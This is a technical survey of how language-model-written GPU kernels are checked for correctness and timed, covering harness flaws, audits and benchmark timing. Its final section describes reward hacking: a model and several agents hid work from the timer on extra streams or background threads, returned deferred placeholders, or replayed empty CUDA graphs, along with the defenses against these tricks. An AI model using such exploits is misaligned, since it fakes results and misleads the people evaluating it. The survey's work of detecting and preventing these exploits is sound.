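Choosing better inputs raises fault detection with less computation than adding more inputs. Du and colleagues used their results to choose two inputs per task, often an ordinary random one and one aimed at a particular weakness. These two detected 98.0% of the faults, compared with 83.1% for the five official inputs. To check that the inputs weren't merely fitted to known faults, the team chose new ones using half of the faults, and these detected 94.8% of the other half.

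Measured by the same method, *KernelBench-Verified* detects 8.5 percentage points more faults than the standard test. The hidden inputs account for 4.0 of these points, and the tighter tolerance of 0.001 accounts for the other 4.5. Multiplying the inputs by a constant can't expose a fault in the code that handles leftover elements if the input size never changes.

Tests on complete neural networks can miss even more faults. They missed 90% of the planted faults in VGG-19, a long chain of similar layers, compared with 11% in ResNet-18, which regularly rescales its intermediate values. Both figures include some changes that may be harmless. All of these percentages describe artificial faults in fairly simple kernels, so they measure how well the tests catch such faults, not how often a language model makes them.

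Fuzzing, which automatically generates many varied inputs, can also reveal hidden faults. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* tested it on 26 kernels, 16 correct and 10 with planted bugs. The fuzzer varied the inputs' values and sizes, deliberately including irregular sizes such as 3 and 1,025, and compared each result with a 64-bit calculation on the CPU. On five types of GPU, it flagged all ten faulty kernels and none of the correct ones. The softmax kernel with zero padding failed on 13 of 30 random cases, but on none of ten cases with regular sizes.

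The paper also reports that a typical benchmark test, with one fixed shape, passes all ten faulty kernels, but this claim is less convincing. One bug doubles every output by leaving out the factor of one half in GELU, a common activation function. On ordinary inputs, this error is far above a tolerance of 0.01. When Li and colleagues ran the same 26 kernels for *KernelMutate*, a test with five random inputs and that tolerance detected all ten bugs. They may have used different sizes, but the result suggests that most of these bugs are not hard to find. Du and colleagues' thousands of faults are better evidence of what the standard test misses.

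### Audits of kernels that had passed

Several teams have retested real generated kernels that a harness had accepted. Their estimates of the share that fail range from under 10% to over 60%, mainly because the teams disagree about what a correct kernel has to do.

In *KernelMutate*, 548 of the 838 kernels passed a test with five random inputs. Further tests on 32-bit numbers, the format the kernels were written for, exposed a problem in 136 of them, or about a quarter. Another 362 had problems only with 16-bit numbers, and nearly all of those failed to run. Most of their publishers had never promised 16-bit support, so these failures are weak evidence that the kernels are incorrect. Some of the 136 cases are also debatable. For example, one ReLU kernel returns the right output but also overwrites the negative numbers in its input, which matters only if the program needs the original values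 later.

Shah and Shrestha examined 2,638 Triton kernels from a public training set that recorded a speedup for each one. They found at least one violation in 62.1% of the kernels. Some of their checks require no tolerance, and 39.5% of the kernels failed at least one of those, so stricter limits on rounding error cannot explain these failures.

Most of the 39.5% comes from one check, which places infinities and NaNs in the input. Without it, the share falls to 8.7%. NaN stands for "not a number" and results from undefined calculations such as 0/0. PyTorch normally passes these values on, so the programmer can see that something has gone wrong. Many of the generated kernels returned an ordinary number instead. Shah and Shrestha count this as a failure because the kernels were meant to replace PyTorch code exactly. That is reasonable for a kernel in a training run, where a hidden NaN can spoil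 later results, but the original tasks didn't test for it.

*KernelAudit* reports the highest failure rates and uses the widest definition of failure. It audited 716 kernels from seven collections, including some built to break the rules. Of the kernels that a harness accepted and the audit could classify, 51.7% to 66.9% failed, depending on the harness. In the two main collections of generated CUDA code, only 4% to 10% of the accepted kernels showed evidence of wrong outputs, while 52% to 68% left the main calculation to PyTorch or an NVIDIA library.

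Comparing outputs can't detect such a substitution, since the library returns the right answer. Li and colleagues instead replaced the result of the suspected library call with random noise and checked whether the kernel's final output changed. If it did, the kernel depended on the library. But the original prompts had not banned these calls, so many of the kernels that failed broke a rule that the auditors added. Human reviewers, who accepted library use if the code declared it, judged 44% to 52% of the same accepted kernels defective. Across a wider sample, the audit passed only about 63% of the kernels that the reviewers considered clean, excluding those it could not decide.

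An earlier audit by Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), used test cases written by a language model. According to Zhang and colleagues, it found that KernelBench overestimated correctness on Level 1 by 31%. Zhu and colleagues also criticised the benchmark for not testing tensors whose elements are spread out in memory.

### Kernels that fail on a later run

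A test that compares outputs from only one run can accept a kernel that returns wrong answers on later runs. *KernelAudit* includes a kernel for the exponential and square root that passed on its first run but failed on the second and third, when its largest relative error reached 17.8.

Shah and Shrestha ran each kernel five times on the same input and required bit-for-bit identical results. About 5% of the kernels failed. A kernel can fail this test even if its results stay within normal rounding error, because it may add numbers in a different order on each run. They also used the check to look for kernels that reuse their output memory. One matrix multiplication kernel returned its result in the same place every time, so a second call would overwrite the first result. This saved the time needed to allocate new memory and contributed to a recorded speedup of 4.04.

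A kernel that does nothing can also pass if its output memory already holds the correct answer. Scaling Intelligence Lab describes cases in which the harness ran the reference first and the generated code then received the same memory for its output, with the reference's result still in it. Running the generated kernel first prevents this, and Martínez and Sorensen note that the developers of Kevin, a model trained to write CUDA, made that change.

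A production server may run several kernels on one GPU at the same time, and they compete for computing units and memory. This can change the order in which blocks run and how long each thread takes. A kernel with a missing barrier may therefore pass every test on an otherwise idle GPU and fail on a busy one. Repeating the test five times on the idle GPU might not expose the fault. A more realistic test would run other work alongside the kernel and check the outputs throughout, but it would take longer, and its failures would be harder to reproduce.

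### Correct kernels that fail

Errors in the harness can also make a correct kernel look wrong. A convolution layer starts with random weights. The harness builds one copy of the layer for the reference and another for the generated kernel, and it must set the same random seed before building each. Agarwal and colleagues at first forgot to do this, so the two copies had different weights and three correct convolution kernels appeared to have errors of 140%. The team found several of its measurement mistakes by putting a known-correct handwritten kernel through the whole procedure.

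A tolerance can be too strict as well. For KernelBench's task of multiplying a matrix by a vector, Martínez and Sorensen submitted textbook matrix multiplication, which adds the products one after another. It failed the test, with a largest difference of 53.5. The algorithm was correct, but PyTorch adds the products in a different order, and rounding errors had built up over the long sum.

Tightening the tolerance can therefore cause correct kernels to fail. Shah and Shrestha cite a companion paper to *The Correctness Illusion* that set a separate tolerance for each operation and number format, based on the errors of correct kernels. The share of faulty cases detected rose from 73.2% to 82.4%, but false alarms on correct kernels rose from none to 20 in 1,882 cases.

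Harsh inputs can make correct kernels fail even if the tolerance stays the same. Suppose a kernel adds 4,096 large numbers, half positive and half negative. The sum may be close to zero, so the relative tolerance allows almost no error, but the rounding errors still grow with the size of the inputs. Du and colleagues found that correct kernels begin to fail such a test when the inputs are about 300 times their normal size. Large numbers of the same sign don't cause this problem, because the allowed error grows with the sum.

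They also built a fuzzer from the description in *The Correctness Illusion*, with inputs spread over six powers of ten, and it rejected correct kernels 107 times. The original fuzzer had no false alarms on its 16 correct kernels. The two results are compatible because the reconstruction used different tolerances and many more tasks, but they show that a fuzzer with no false alarms on a few kernels may still produce some when tested more widely.

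Du and colleagues found that in two Level 3 tasks, the reference PyTorch program gave different outputs with 32-bit and 64-bit numbers, and the difference was larger than the benchmark allows. In one of the tasks, it reached 0.74. A generated kernel could be closer to the true answer than the reference and still fail, so a score on either task means very little.

The overall rate of false rejections is uncertain. The six harnesses in *KernelAudit* rejected between 5% and 12% of the kernels that passed the audit, including kernels that a harness could not run.

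### Stronger checks and their costs

The simplest repair is to measure the error relative to the whole output. Agarwal and colleagues add up the squares of all the differences, take the square root, and divide it by the same quantity for the reference:

$$\frac{\lVert \hat{y} - y \rVert}{\lVert y \rVert} < 0.02$$

Here y is the reference output and ŷ is the generated one. A tensor of zeros has a relative error of 1 and fails, however small the correct numbers are. The check takes almost no compute, but it averages over the output, so it can miss a few wrong elements among millions of correct ones. If a kernel wrongly returned zero for one element in 10,000 and all the correct values were of similar size, the error would be only 0.01. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also limit the largest single difference to 5% of the largest reference value. Errors in elements much smaller than the largest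 one can still pass.

A harness can also count how much of the output the kernel has written and compare this with the reference. This exposes the softmax kernel that wrote only 0.3% of its output. Agarwal and colleagues say that any one of their checks detects both of their faulty softmax kernels, but counting alone would miss the one that worked in pieces, because it filled its whole output with wrong values.

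Some operations have an invariant, a property that every correct output must satisfy. In softmax, each row must add up to 1, and the outputs of both faulty kernels break this rule. Checking an invariant requires no reference program, but someone has to find an invariant for each operation. An output can also satisfy the invariant and still be wrong. If a kernel ignored its input and set every element to 1/393,216, each row would still add up to 1. The relative error would be about 0.28 and would reveal the fault, which is a good reason to use both checks.

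Wider testing takes more computing time. The full set of tests in *KernelMutate* used about 78 GPU-hours per 1,000 kernels, compared with 25 for five random inputs. Li and colleagues then used planted faults to decide which tests to run first, which reduced the computing time by 26% and flagged the same 692 kernels. However, for 16 of the kernels that had passed the five-input test, this faster version found only a 16-bit problem where the full set had found a 32-bit one. On the 16 correct kernels from *The Correctness Illusion*, the full set raised seven alarms and the faster version raised two. Some of these alarms involved numbers close to the largest that the format can hold, and Li and colleagues could not determine whether the kernels were at fault.

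NVIDIA's racecheck can find faults that leave the output within the tolerance, and it flagged the softmax kernel with the missing barrier. But it checks only shared memory, and Martínez and Sorensen also saw it report conflicts, which may be false alarms, in NVIDIA's own optimised matrix multiplication kernels.

Formal proof removes the need to choose test inputs. Martínez and Sorensen used Kuiper, a language in which the programmer states what a kernel must compute and a computer checks a proof that the code does so. For matrix multiplication, the programmer states that each output element equals the product of the corresponding row and column. The proof covers all permitted inputs, can cover many sizes at once, and rules out invalid memory access and conflicts between threads. Kuiper then translates the program into CUDA. Coding agents wrote almost all of the code, and the team obtained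 verified kernels for all 100 Level 1 tasks.

The main drawback is that the model has to write in Kuiper and supply the proof along with the kernel. Checking ordinary CUDA afterwards is harder. ProofWright, which attempts this, proved that 74% of Level 1 kernels were free of memory errors and thread conflicts, but proved the results correct for only 14%. A verified Kuiper kernel can still be too inaccurate to use, because for some tasks Kuiper proves only that the formula is algebraically right and sets no limit on the rounding error. All 100 kernels also passed KernelBench's tests, and the numerical comparison in those tests is the only check on accuracy for tasks without a rounding limit.

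## Why a correct kernel can be slow

A correctness test compares a kernel's output with a reference output. The kernel's running time depends on how it computed its output, mainly on how much data it moved and how much of the GPU sat idle. A programmer can change both without changing the output, so one correct kernel may take hundreds of times as long as another.

### Extra trips through main memory

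Missed fusion is the easiest cause to calculate. Suppose a program adds 1 to each of 2^28 numbers (about 268 million), doubles the results and replaces negative values with zero. In 32-bit format, the list takes up 1.07 GB. Three separate kernels each read and write the whole list, while a fused kernel reads it once and writes it once. With a memory bandwidth of 2 terabytes a second, the times are:

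```
Unfused:  3 × (1.07 GB read + 1.07 GB written) = 6.4 GB,  3.2 ms
Fused:    1 × (1.07 GB read + 1.07 GB written) = 2.1 GB,  1.1 ms
```

Both versions return identical numbers and pass the same test. The calculation is idealised because it assumes that the kernels use the full bandwidth and that nothing else takes time. Ignoring the arithmetic is reasonable because an A100 needs only about 0.04 ms for it at its rated speed. The intermediate lists are far too large for the L2 cache. Lists of a few megabytes might stay in the cache, and fusion would then save less.

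Measurements for softmax come close to this kind of estimate. Triton's tutorial *Fused Softmax* writes the operation as five PyTorch steps, which find each row's maximum, subtract it, take exponentials, add them up and divide. Together these steps move about eight numbers to or from memory for every element of the matrix, while a fused kernel moves two, so the fused kernel should be about four times as fast. On 4,096 rows of 4,096 numbers, it was 4.1 times as fast, but only 6% faster than PyTorch's built-in softmax, which is also fused. On rows of 256 numbers, it took about one and a half times as long as the built-in softmax.

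Fusion can also work as intended but save almost no time. Zhang and colleagues found many generated kernels that used less memory because they fused operations, but ran no faster. Most tasks in KernelBench's Levels 2 and 3 are compute-bound, so moving less data saves little time. In *Correct First, Fast Second*, a typical successful Level 2 kernel left the convolution to PyTorch and fused two of the later steps, for a speedup of 1.01.

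### Reading memory in the wrong order

A single pass over the data can still move too much of it if the reads are scattered. NVIDIA's *Unlock GPU Performance* demonstrates this with two kernels that double every number in a matrix and add 1. C++ stores a matrix row by row, and the kernels differ only in how they calculate a number's position:

```
Fast:  position = row × width + column
Slow:  position = column × height + row
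```

Neighbouring threads work on neighbouring numbers in the fast kernel and on numbers a whole row apart in the slow one. On a square matrix, both kernels update every number exactly once, so their outputs match. When NVIDIA ran them on 2^28 numbers, each made 8.4 million read requests, but the fast kernel fetched 1.07 GB to serve those requests and the slow kernel fetched 8.6 GB.

The running time need not rise eightfold. Figures from NVIDIA's profiler imply that a similar pair of kernels, which read a list, take about 1.7 ms with ordered reads and 7.4 ms with scattered ones. Both kernels write their results in order, so the slow one moves no extra data when writing. Caches also reduce the slowdown from smaller mistakes. According to NVIDIA's *CUDA C++ Best Practices Guide*, a warp whose reads start slightly off a 32-byte boundary needs five fetches instead of four, which should cut the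 bandwidth to 80%. A V100 kept about 90%, because neighbouring warps reused the extra data.

When an algorithm needs data in a different order from the one it is stored in, the usual remedy is to copy the data into shared memory in the stored order and rearrange it there. But shared memory can also slow a kernel. It has 32 banks, each of which can supply one 4-byte number per clock cycle. If all the threads of a warp request different numbers from the same bank, the hardware serves them one at a time, and bandwidth falls to 1/32 of its maximum.

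### Tile sizes and unused Tensor Cores

A matrix multiplication kernel uses the same numbers many times, so its speed depends on how often it fetches them again. Each element of the product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices needs one row and one column, or 8,192 numbers. If every thread fetched its own row and column from main memory, the kernel would move 550 GB, which takes 275 ms at 2 terabytes a second. The arithmetic needs only 7 ms on an A100, even without Tensor Cores.

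Fast kernels divide the matrices into tiles. A block loads a small square from each matrix into shared memory and uses every loaded number for many results. Tiles 32 numbers wide reduce the traffic to 17 GB, which takes 8.6 ms to move, still slightly longer than the arithmetic. Tiles 128 wide reduce it to 4.3 GB, or 2.1 ms, and the kernel becomes compute-bound. These figures ignore the caches, which would serve some of the repeated reads. Larger tiles can be slower, because each one takes up more registers and shared memory, which leaves room for fewer blocks on each SM. A small matrix may also have too few large tiles to occupy every SM.

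Simon Boehm (2022), in *How to Optimize a CUDA Matmul Kernel for cuBLAS-like Performance*, starts with a simple kernel and improves it step by step. The table compares its speed with that of NVIDIA's cuBLAS library on 32-bit numbers:

| Version of the kernel | Speed relative to cuBLAS |
|---|---|
| One thread per result, scattered reads | 1.3% |
| Ordered reads | 8.5% |
| Tiles in shared memory | 12.8% |
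| Several results per thread, in a line | 36.5% |
| Several results per thread, in a square | 68.7% |

All five versions calculate the same product, but the last is about 50 times as fast as the first.

None of them uses Tensor Cores. On Boehm's GPU, cuBLAS ran 2.5 times as fast when it used them in TF32 and 3.5 times as fast in a 16-bit format. The algorithm falls further behind on newer hardware. cudaforfun's *Outperforming cuBLAS on H100* reports that it reaches only 4% of cuBLAS's speed on an H100, one of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs.

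A kernel also has to supply the Tensor Cores with data quickly enough. JAX's *Writing high-performance matrix multiplication kernels for Blackwell*, a guide for the generation of GPUs after Hopper, begins with a basic kernel that uses 37.6% of the Tensor Cores' capacity. Six changes, mostly to the tiling and the division of work among warps, raise this to 69.4%, compared with 63.4% for cuBLAS.

A correctness tolerance that is too strict for TF32 can prevent a kernel from using Tensor Cores, so it may have to run on the slower CUDA cores.

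Poor tile sizes may cause slowness less often than this arithmetic suggests. In one small experiment, Agarwal and colleagues tried 12 tile configurations on each of nine generated kernels. The combined speedup was only 1.012, and no kernel went from slower than the baseline to faster. For seven of the nine, the model's original choice was the best or within 2% of it. The search changed only the tile settings, so it couldn't fix a poor algorithm.

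### Idle threads, atomic operations and launches

A read from main memory takes a long time. An SM covers the wait by switching to other warps, which works only if there are enough of them. Suppose a read takes 500 nanoseconds. To sustain 2 terabytes a second, the GPU must have a megabyte of reads in progress at any moment, or about 250,000 4-byte numbers. A single block of 256 threads, each waiting for one number, would read only about 2 gigabytes a second, a thousandth of the bandwidth.

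The number of threads an SM can hold depends on how many registers each thread uses. An SM with 65,536 registers can hold eight blocks of 256 threads if each thread uses 32 registers, but only two if each uses 128. Shared memory imposes a similar limit. The softmax code in Triton's tutorial calculates both limits before launching the kernel and sets the number of blocks to match. A kernel launched without this step returns the same answer but may leave much of the GPU idle.

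The algorithm can also leave threads idle. One thread needs 4,095 additions to sum 4,096 numbers. If 2,048 threads add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, they finish in 12 rounds.

Threads in different blocks often use atomic operations to add to a shared total. An atomic addition reads the old value, adds to it and writes it back in one indivisible step, so that no thread erases another's contribution. But additions to the same place in memory happen one at a time. If a GPU completed one per nanosecond, a kernel that used a separate atomic addition for each of 2^28 numbers would take 0.27 seconds, while reading the numbers at 2 terabytes a second takes about half a millisecond. A better kernel computes the same sum, apart from rounding, by having each block of 1,024 threads add up its own numbers first. That leaves 262,144 atomic additions, which would take about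 0.26 ms.

Launch overhead matters most for small tasks. While the GPU runs a long kernel, the CPU can prepare the next launch, which hides most of the overhead. Very short kernels finish before the next launch is ready. At 5 microseconds per launch, a chain of 20 tiny operations takes at least 100 microseconds, however good the kernels are. Combining the operations into one kernel removes most of the delay. Agarwal and colleagues tested a generated kernel that replaces eight separate table lookups and a joining step with a single launch, and its speedup was 6.9.

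### How often correct kernels are slow

Wang and colleagues timed the KernelBenchX kernels that passed their correctness tests. Of these, 46.6% were slower than eager PyTorch, and the median speedup was 1.0008. The average speedups were higher because a few very fast kernels can raise an average without moving the median. They were 1.15 for GEAK, 1.26 for Claude, 1.35 for AutoTriton and 1.41 for KernelAgent. KernelAgent's average comes mostly from Math tasks. The share of slow kernels depended heavily on the GPU.

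A stronger model narrows the gap but doesn't close it. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, GPT-5.6 solved 51 of 56 single-operation tasks but beat the baseline on only 22. This baseline was harder to beat than the one in KernelBenchX because it was the fastest of several PyTorch timings, including torch.compile. In the same experiment, with one attempt per task, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote more correct kernels than the 14-billion-parameter version but beat the baseline on one task (1.8%) instead of two (3.6%). A difference of one task is very weak evidence that larger models write slower code.

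Slow kernels also turn up when researchers put generated code into existing AI software. In *RealisticTritonBench* (2026), language models passed all the correctness checks in 43.23% of cases. In 25.16% of cases, replacing the original code with the generated kernel made the whole system slower or its model less accurate. That figure doesn't separate the two problems. The failures the researchers examined often involved unnecessary operations. For example, one kernel always did calculations that the original did only when needed.

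### A kernel that recalculates every address

The clearest example in KernelBenchX is a task called expand_where, which uses a condition to choose each output value from one of two inputs. The inputs may have different shapes. If one has a single column and the output has a thousand, the program must behave as if that column were repeated a thousand times.

GEAK's kernel handles this with a general method that works for any combination of shapes. In outline, each thread does the following for each output position:

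```
rest = position in the output
for each dimension:
    coordinate = rest // number of elements per step in this dimension
    rest = remainder of that division
    for each of the three inputs:
        look up its size and spacing in this dimension
        update the address to read from
select one value and write it
```

In an output with rows of 1,000 numbers, position 5,003 becomes row 5, column 3 (counting from zero). The kernel uses these coordinates to find the right element of each input. For an output with four dimensions, a thread does four divisions and 24 lookups before it can select a single number, and the thread next to it repeats nearly all of this work.

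The kernel passed the correctness test but took about 13 times as long as eager PyTorch (0.076 times the speed). GEAK's first version hadn't compiled and its second had matched the wrong elements, and the slow method finally gave the right answer. A faster kernel could skip computing the coordinates when all the inputs have the same shape, or treat the sizes as constants so that the compiler can simplify the divisions. A model can pass the correctness test without doing either.

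### Which slow kernels can be repaired

*Correct but Slow* (Li, Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) examines why such kernels are slow and whether better code would make them faster. It compares 22 kernels, written in Triton and in TileLang (another tile-based language), with the optimised library operations they would replace. The kernels cover five categories of operation and were run on A100 and GH200 GPUs.

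The most extreme case was a TileLang kernel for LayerNorm, which rescales a set of numbers using their mean and variance. The code followed TileLang's normal style and passed KernelBench's correctness check, but it ran more than 300 times slower than PyTorch. The check can therefore accept a very slow kernel, though the experiment doesn't measure how often language models write one.

For TileLang kernels that normalize data or add it up, Li, Rathnasuriya and Yang attribute the slowdowns mainly to mistakes that a programmer can fix. Some kernels added numbers one after another instead of splitting the work across many threads. Others converted numbers between formats unnecessarily. Adding sequentially can easily make a kernel hundreds of times slower, since it leaves 255 threads idle in a block of 256.

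Convolutions and large matrix multiplications remained slower than the library versions even after optimisation. Part of the gap came from the instructions that the compiler generated, and part from automatic tuning that did not cover enough settings. Very little came from the libraries' ability to choose among several algorithms. Slow results for these operations are therefore partly due to the language and its compiler, and it is unfair for a benchmark to attribute them entirely to the model.

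*TileBench* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also found that the language a kernel is written in affects its speed. The study compared kernels of similar structure in Triton and in cuTile, NVIDIA's own tile-based language, on a B200 GPU. cuTile was faster for a small group of kernels suited to Tensor Cores and the chip's hardware for moving tiles, while Triton was faster for many irregular and memory-bound operations.

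Li, Rathnasuriya and Yang propose finding slow kernels without testing every size, by comparing each kernel's speed with the library's and with the hardware limit. Together, the two comparisons flagged every inefficient kernel among the 22 and separated the repairable ones from the rest.

### Where correctness and speed coincide

Correct kernels are most likely to be fast when each output depends on a single input at the same position. KernelBenchX's logit task limits each number x to a range between 0 and 1 and calculates log(x / (1 − x)). GEAK, Claude and AutoTriton all solved it with a speedup of about 3.35 on an RTX 4090, and the kernels from GEAK and Claude were nearly identical. In the obvious program, each thread handles neighbouring numbers, so the reads are in order. There are no tiles to choose and no totals to share between blocks, so the first correct version is likely to be close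 to the fastest.

A large speedup on such a task still depends on the baseline. If PyTorch already makes one efficient pass over the data, a new kernel can do little more than match it. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, the generated kernel was faster because it skipped work. To multiply two upper-triangular matrices, whose entries below the diagonal are all zero, PyTorch calculates the full product and then clears the lower half. The generated kernel wrote only the upper half.

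For matrix multiplication and convolution, the obvious program is correct but extremely slow, and the baseline is cuBLAS or cuDNN. *CuTeGen* (2026), which describes an agent that writes kernels with NVIDIA's CuTe library, argues that most generated kernels fail when beating PyTorch requires precise control of tiles, shared memory and instruction order.

Average speedups can hide this difficulty. Correct kernels in *Correct First, Fast Second* averaged between 0.97 and 0.99 times the speed of eager PyTorch, but on the large matrix multiplications, the small model's correct answers matched PyTorch only because they called PyTorch's own matrix multiplication. The real gains came from fusing steps that need little computation after a convolution, and from a matrix multiplication with an unusual shape on which cuBLAS uses the GPU poorly, where the kernel had a speedup of 1.23.

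Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons why models write correct code more readily than fast code. First, training data consists mostly of programs without running times, so a model can learn what an efficient kernel looks like without learning when it is efficient. Second, the methods they tested weren't designed to take information about the GPU as input. Both reasons are plausible, but KernelBenchX didn't test them by changing the training data or adding the missing information.

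Agarwal and colleagues tried something close to the second change by putting the exact tensor sizes in the prompt. This fixed a defect in elementwise kernels, but in 12 of 19 cases the model kept the same tiles for matrix multiplication. Asking directly for a faster kernel didn't help much either. Across 11 working kernels and two rounds, the overall speedup was 1.000, and the model returned one kernel unchanged even though it was 67 times slower than the baseline. *Compiler-Grounded Hierarchical Diagnosis for LLM-Based Triton Kernel Optimization* (2026) points out that a model can learn from a measured time alone that a kernel is slow, but rarely why.

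## Measuring running time and detecting code that evades it

A kernel's measured running time depends on its code, the state of the GPU and how the harness measures it. In *ThunderKittens 2.0*, a release post for their kernel-writing library, Sul and Ré (2026) estimate that ordinary choices in designing a timing test can change a result by up to 10%. Generated code that does its work outside the timed period can distort a result far more.

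### Why GPU timings go wrong

The CPU launches a kernel and doesn't wait for it to finish. A CPU timer can therefore stop while the GPU is still working, and mostly measure the launch. MLC's *Measuring and Analyzing GPU Kernel Performance* describes two remedies. The program can make the CPU wait for the GPU before reading the clock, and the result then includes the time spent in Python and on the launch. Or it can use CUDA events, which are markers in the GPU's queue. The GPU records the time when it reaches the markers placed before and after the kernel.

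Events don't completely remove the CPU's influence. If the GPU reaches the first marker before the CPU has submitted the kernel, the measured time includes the GPU's wait. This hardly matters for a long kernel, but Scaling Intelligence Lab found dozens of KernelBench tasks that took only microseconds on an H100. Suppose a task takes 13 microseconds, of which 5 are overhead. A kernel that halves the GPU's work takes 9 microseconds, so its measured speedup is 1.4 instead of 2. The lab enlarged these tasks so that they take between 1 and 15 milliseconds. The ReLU task, for example, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

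The first run of an operation often includes setup. In an example from Jan's *How we (try to) benchmark GPU kernels accurately*, the first call to a matrix multiplication took 2,775.5 microseconds and the second took 22.4, because the first call had to load the cuBLAS kernels.

Later runs can be misleadingly fast because data from the previous run may still be in the L2 cache. On a B200, Sul and Ré measured an L2 bandwidth of roughly 21 terabytes a second, while main memory supplies 8. A memory-bound kernel could therefore appear up to 2.6 times as fast if all its data were in the cache.

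GPUs also change their clock speed according to temperature and power use, and power use depends partly on the numbers in the input. When Sul and Ré timed matrix multiplication kernels from NVIDIA's CUTLASS library with the library's profiler, those kernels ran 100 to 150 trillion operations a second faster than Sul and Ré's own. The profiler rounds inputs to whole numbers by default. This causes less switching in the chip's transistors, so the GPU draws less power and is less likely to slow its clock. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company Standard Kernel analysed in February 2026 how changing clock speeds and power limits distort GPU benchmarks.

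### A timing procedure step by step

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, describe a harness that deals with most of these problems. SOL-ExecBench is NVIDIA's benchmark of 235 tasks taken from 124 AI models, and it runs on the B200. In outline, one timing trial looks like this:

```
start a separate process for the submitted kernel
lock the GPU's clock speed
run the kernel 10 times without timing it
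repeat 50 times:
    copy the inputs to new places in memory
    overwrite the L2 cache
    place the start event, run the kernel, place the end event
read the recorded times from the GPU
```

Running each submission in a separate process prevents it from affecting the next one, and the harness can discard the process after a crash. The harness runs only one timing test at a time on each GPU, because two kernels running at once would compete for memory bandwidth.

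Locking the clock, here at 1,500 MHz, makes results easier to reproduce. NVIDIA suggests a script that locks the clocks, runs the program and then resets them. But the blog post *Limit clock speed and memory speed on an Nvidia GPU* points out that letting the speed vary can be more realistic, because a kernel that draws a lot of power may run at a lower clock speed in normal use, and a locked clock can hide that disadvantage.

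The right amount of warm-up depends on the machine and the kernel. When MLC timed a matrix multiplication on a B200, the results were still falling after 50 warm-up runs but had settled by 500. Sul and Ré also use 500, to let the GPU's power use reach a steady level. The ten warm-up runs in SOL-ExecBench may be enough with locked clocks, which remove one reason for a long warm-up.

To clear the L2 cache, the harness writes zeros over 256 MB of memory before each timed run, outside the timed period. Sul and Ré found that explicit clearing still noticeably lengthens the measured time, even with correctly placed events. They instead rotate through several sets of inputs, so that each set pushes the previous one out of the cache. The sets must total at least three times the cache size, so 40 MB of inputs per set and a 128 MB cache require ten sets. MLC recommends choosing the cache policy that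 matches the intended use. In a running model, a kernel often reads data that the previous kernel just wrote, so an empty cache can be unrealistic too.

Repeated timing matters because run times vary even in a careful setup. After 500 warm-up runs, MLC timed the same matrix multiplication and ReLU 20 times. The median was 105 microseconds, but runs took between 103 and 131. Comparing the slowest run with the fastest would give a speedup of 1.27 for identical code. A median is less sensitive to outliers than a mean. If nine runs take 1 millisecond and one takes 2, the mean is 1.1 and the median is 1. MLC also advises alternating which program the harness times first, so that one of them doesn't always run on a hotter GPU.

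### How the settings differ between harnesses

The original KernelBench harness measured wall-clock time and reported the mean, as Ouyang and colleagues describe. Later users often increased the number of runs. For example, *The FM Agent* (2025), which tests an agent on the hardest KernelBench level, raised the warm-up from 1 run to 32 and the timed runs from 10 to 128. Current harnesses still differ widely:

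| Harness | Warm-up runs | Timed runs | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench-Verified | 3 | 10 | Mean |
| SOL-ExecBench | 10 | 50 in each of 3 trials | Mean |
| KernelBenchX | 25 | 100 | Median |
| Sul and Ré | 500 | 100, back to back | Total time divided by 100 |

Wang and colleagues describe the two KernelBenchX settings as numbers of runs, but these may be durations, because the Triton timing function they use normally takes them in milliseconds. If so, a fast kernel gets many more runs than a slow one.

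KernelBench-Verified uses its three warm-up runs partly to fill the caches, while SOL-ExecBench empties the L2 cache before every timed run. The two harnesses could therefore measure quite different times for the same memory-bound kernel on the same GPU.

When a task's result is the mean of ten timed runs, one slow run can noticeably change it. Zhang and colleagues also keep the fastest correct kernel out of five attempts, which favours kernels that happened to get a short measurement. Neither problem is likely to explain the large drop in GPT-5.5's average speedup under their stricter rules, because random errors largely cancel in an average over almost 250 tasks. The share of tasks on which a model beats PyTorch is less reliable, because many kernels run at close to PyTorch's speed and a small error can change whether they count as faster.

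### Errors in both directions

Agarwal and colleagues re-timed every claimed speedup in a separate process, with an empty L2 cache, 5 warm-up runs and 100 trials. Three of GPT-5.6's claimed speedups disappeared. The remaining 22 had a median of 1.235x, so a timing error of 10% or 20% would matter for many of them.

The team also made the opposite mistake and withdrew a real speedup. Its own timing loop waited for the GPU and then paused between trials. The GPU lowered its clock speed during the pauses, which made the kernel appear slower than it was. After this, the team used only the benchmark's timing function.

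Compiling a kernel just before timing it can also make it look slow. In *Where Did My Microseconds Go?*, Arellano examined a harness that timed the reference, spent about 30 seconds compiling the custom kernel, and then timed it. During the compilation, the operating system moved the program to another CPU core. The new core's cache held none of the data needed to launch kernels, so launches took longer at first. Without warm-up, the custom kernel took 23.64 microseconds, 28% longer than the 18.45 it took after ten warm-up runs.

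The reference took 16.39 microseconds, so the custom kernel appeared 44% slower when it was really about 13% slower. Arellano calls it 12% faster, which contradicts these timings. The error inflated only the custom kernel's measured time, because the harness had already timed the reference. Keeping the program on one core reduced the error to about 2%.

### Work hidden from the timer

Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the evaluation instead of doing the task. An agent that tries many versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest is likely to come across such flaws, because a kernel that evades the timer appears very fast. Lin and colleagues sort the exploits they found into three families: hiding work from the timer, reusing stored results, and tampering with the environment.

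Code can hide work from the timer because CUDA events measure one stream, and a GPU can have several. A stream is a queue of work that the GPU carries out in order. If the harness times one stream while the real calculation runs on another, it may record almost no time. The 2025 paper on CUDA-L1, a system trained to speed up CUDA code, reported that the model had learned to do this. Lin and colleagues also saw agents move work to background Python threads, or return a placeholder that postponed the calculation until the harness compared the outputs.

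A harness can guard against evasion by making the timer wait for all the GPU's work, counting the active threads and accepting only ordinary tensors as outputs. MLC describes a way to time several streams correctly, in which each stream waits for the start marker and the end marker comes only after every stream has finished. But the harness must be able to identify the streams the code uses, and a submission can create its own. SOL-ExecBench therefore bans additional streams.

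One exploit involved a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of launches that a program can replay with little overhead. While recording, the code computed the right answer and passed the correctness test. The replays in the timing loop did nothing and took almost no time. This happened because one library had failed to pass a stream on to another, a mistake that a programmer could also make by accident. A harness could detect the fault by changing the input values between timed runs and checking the outputs of those runs.

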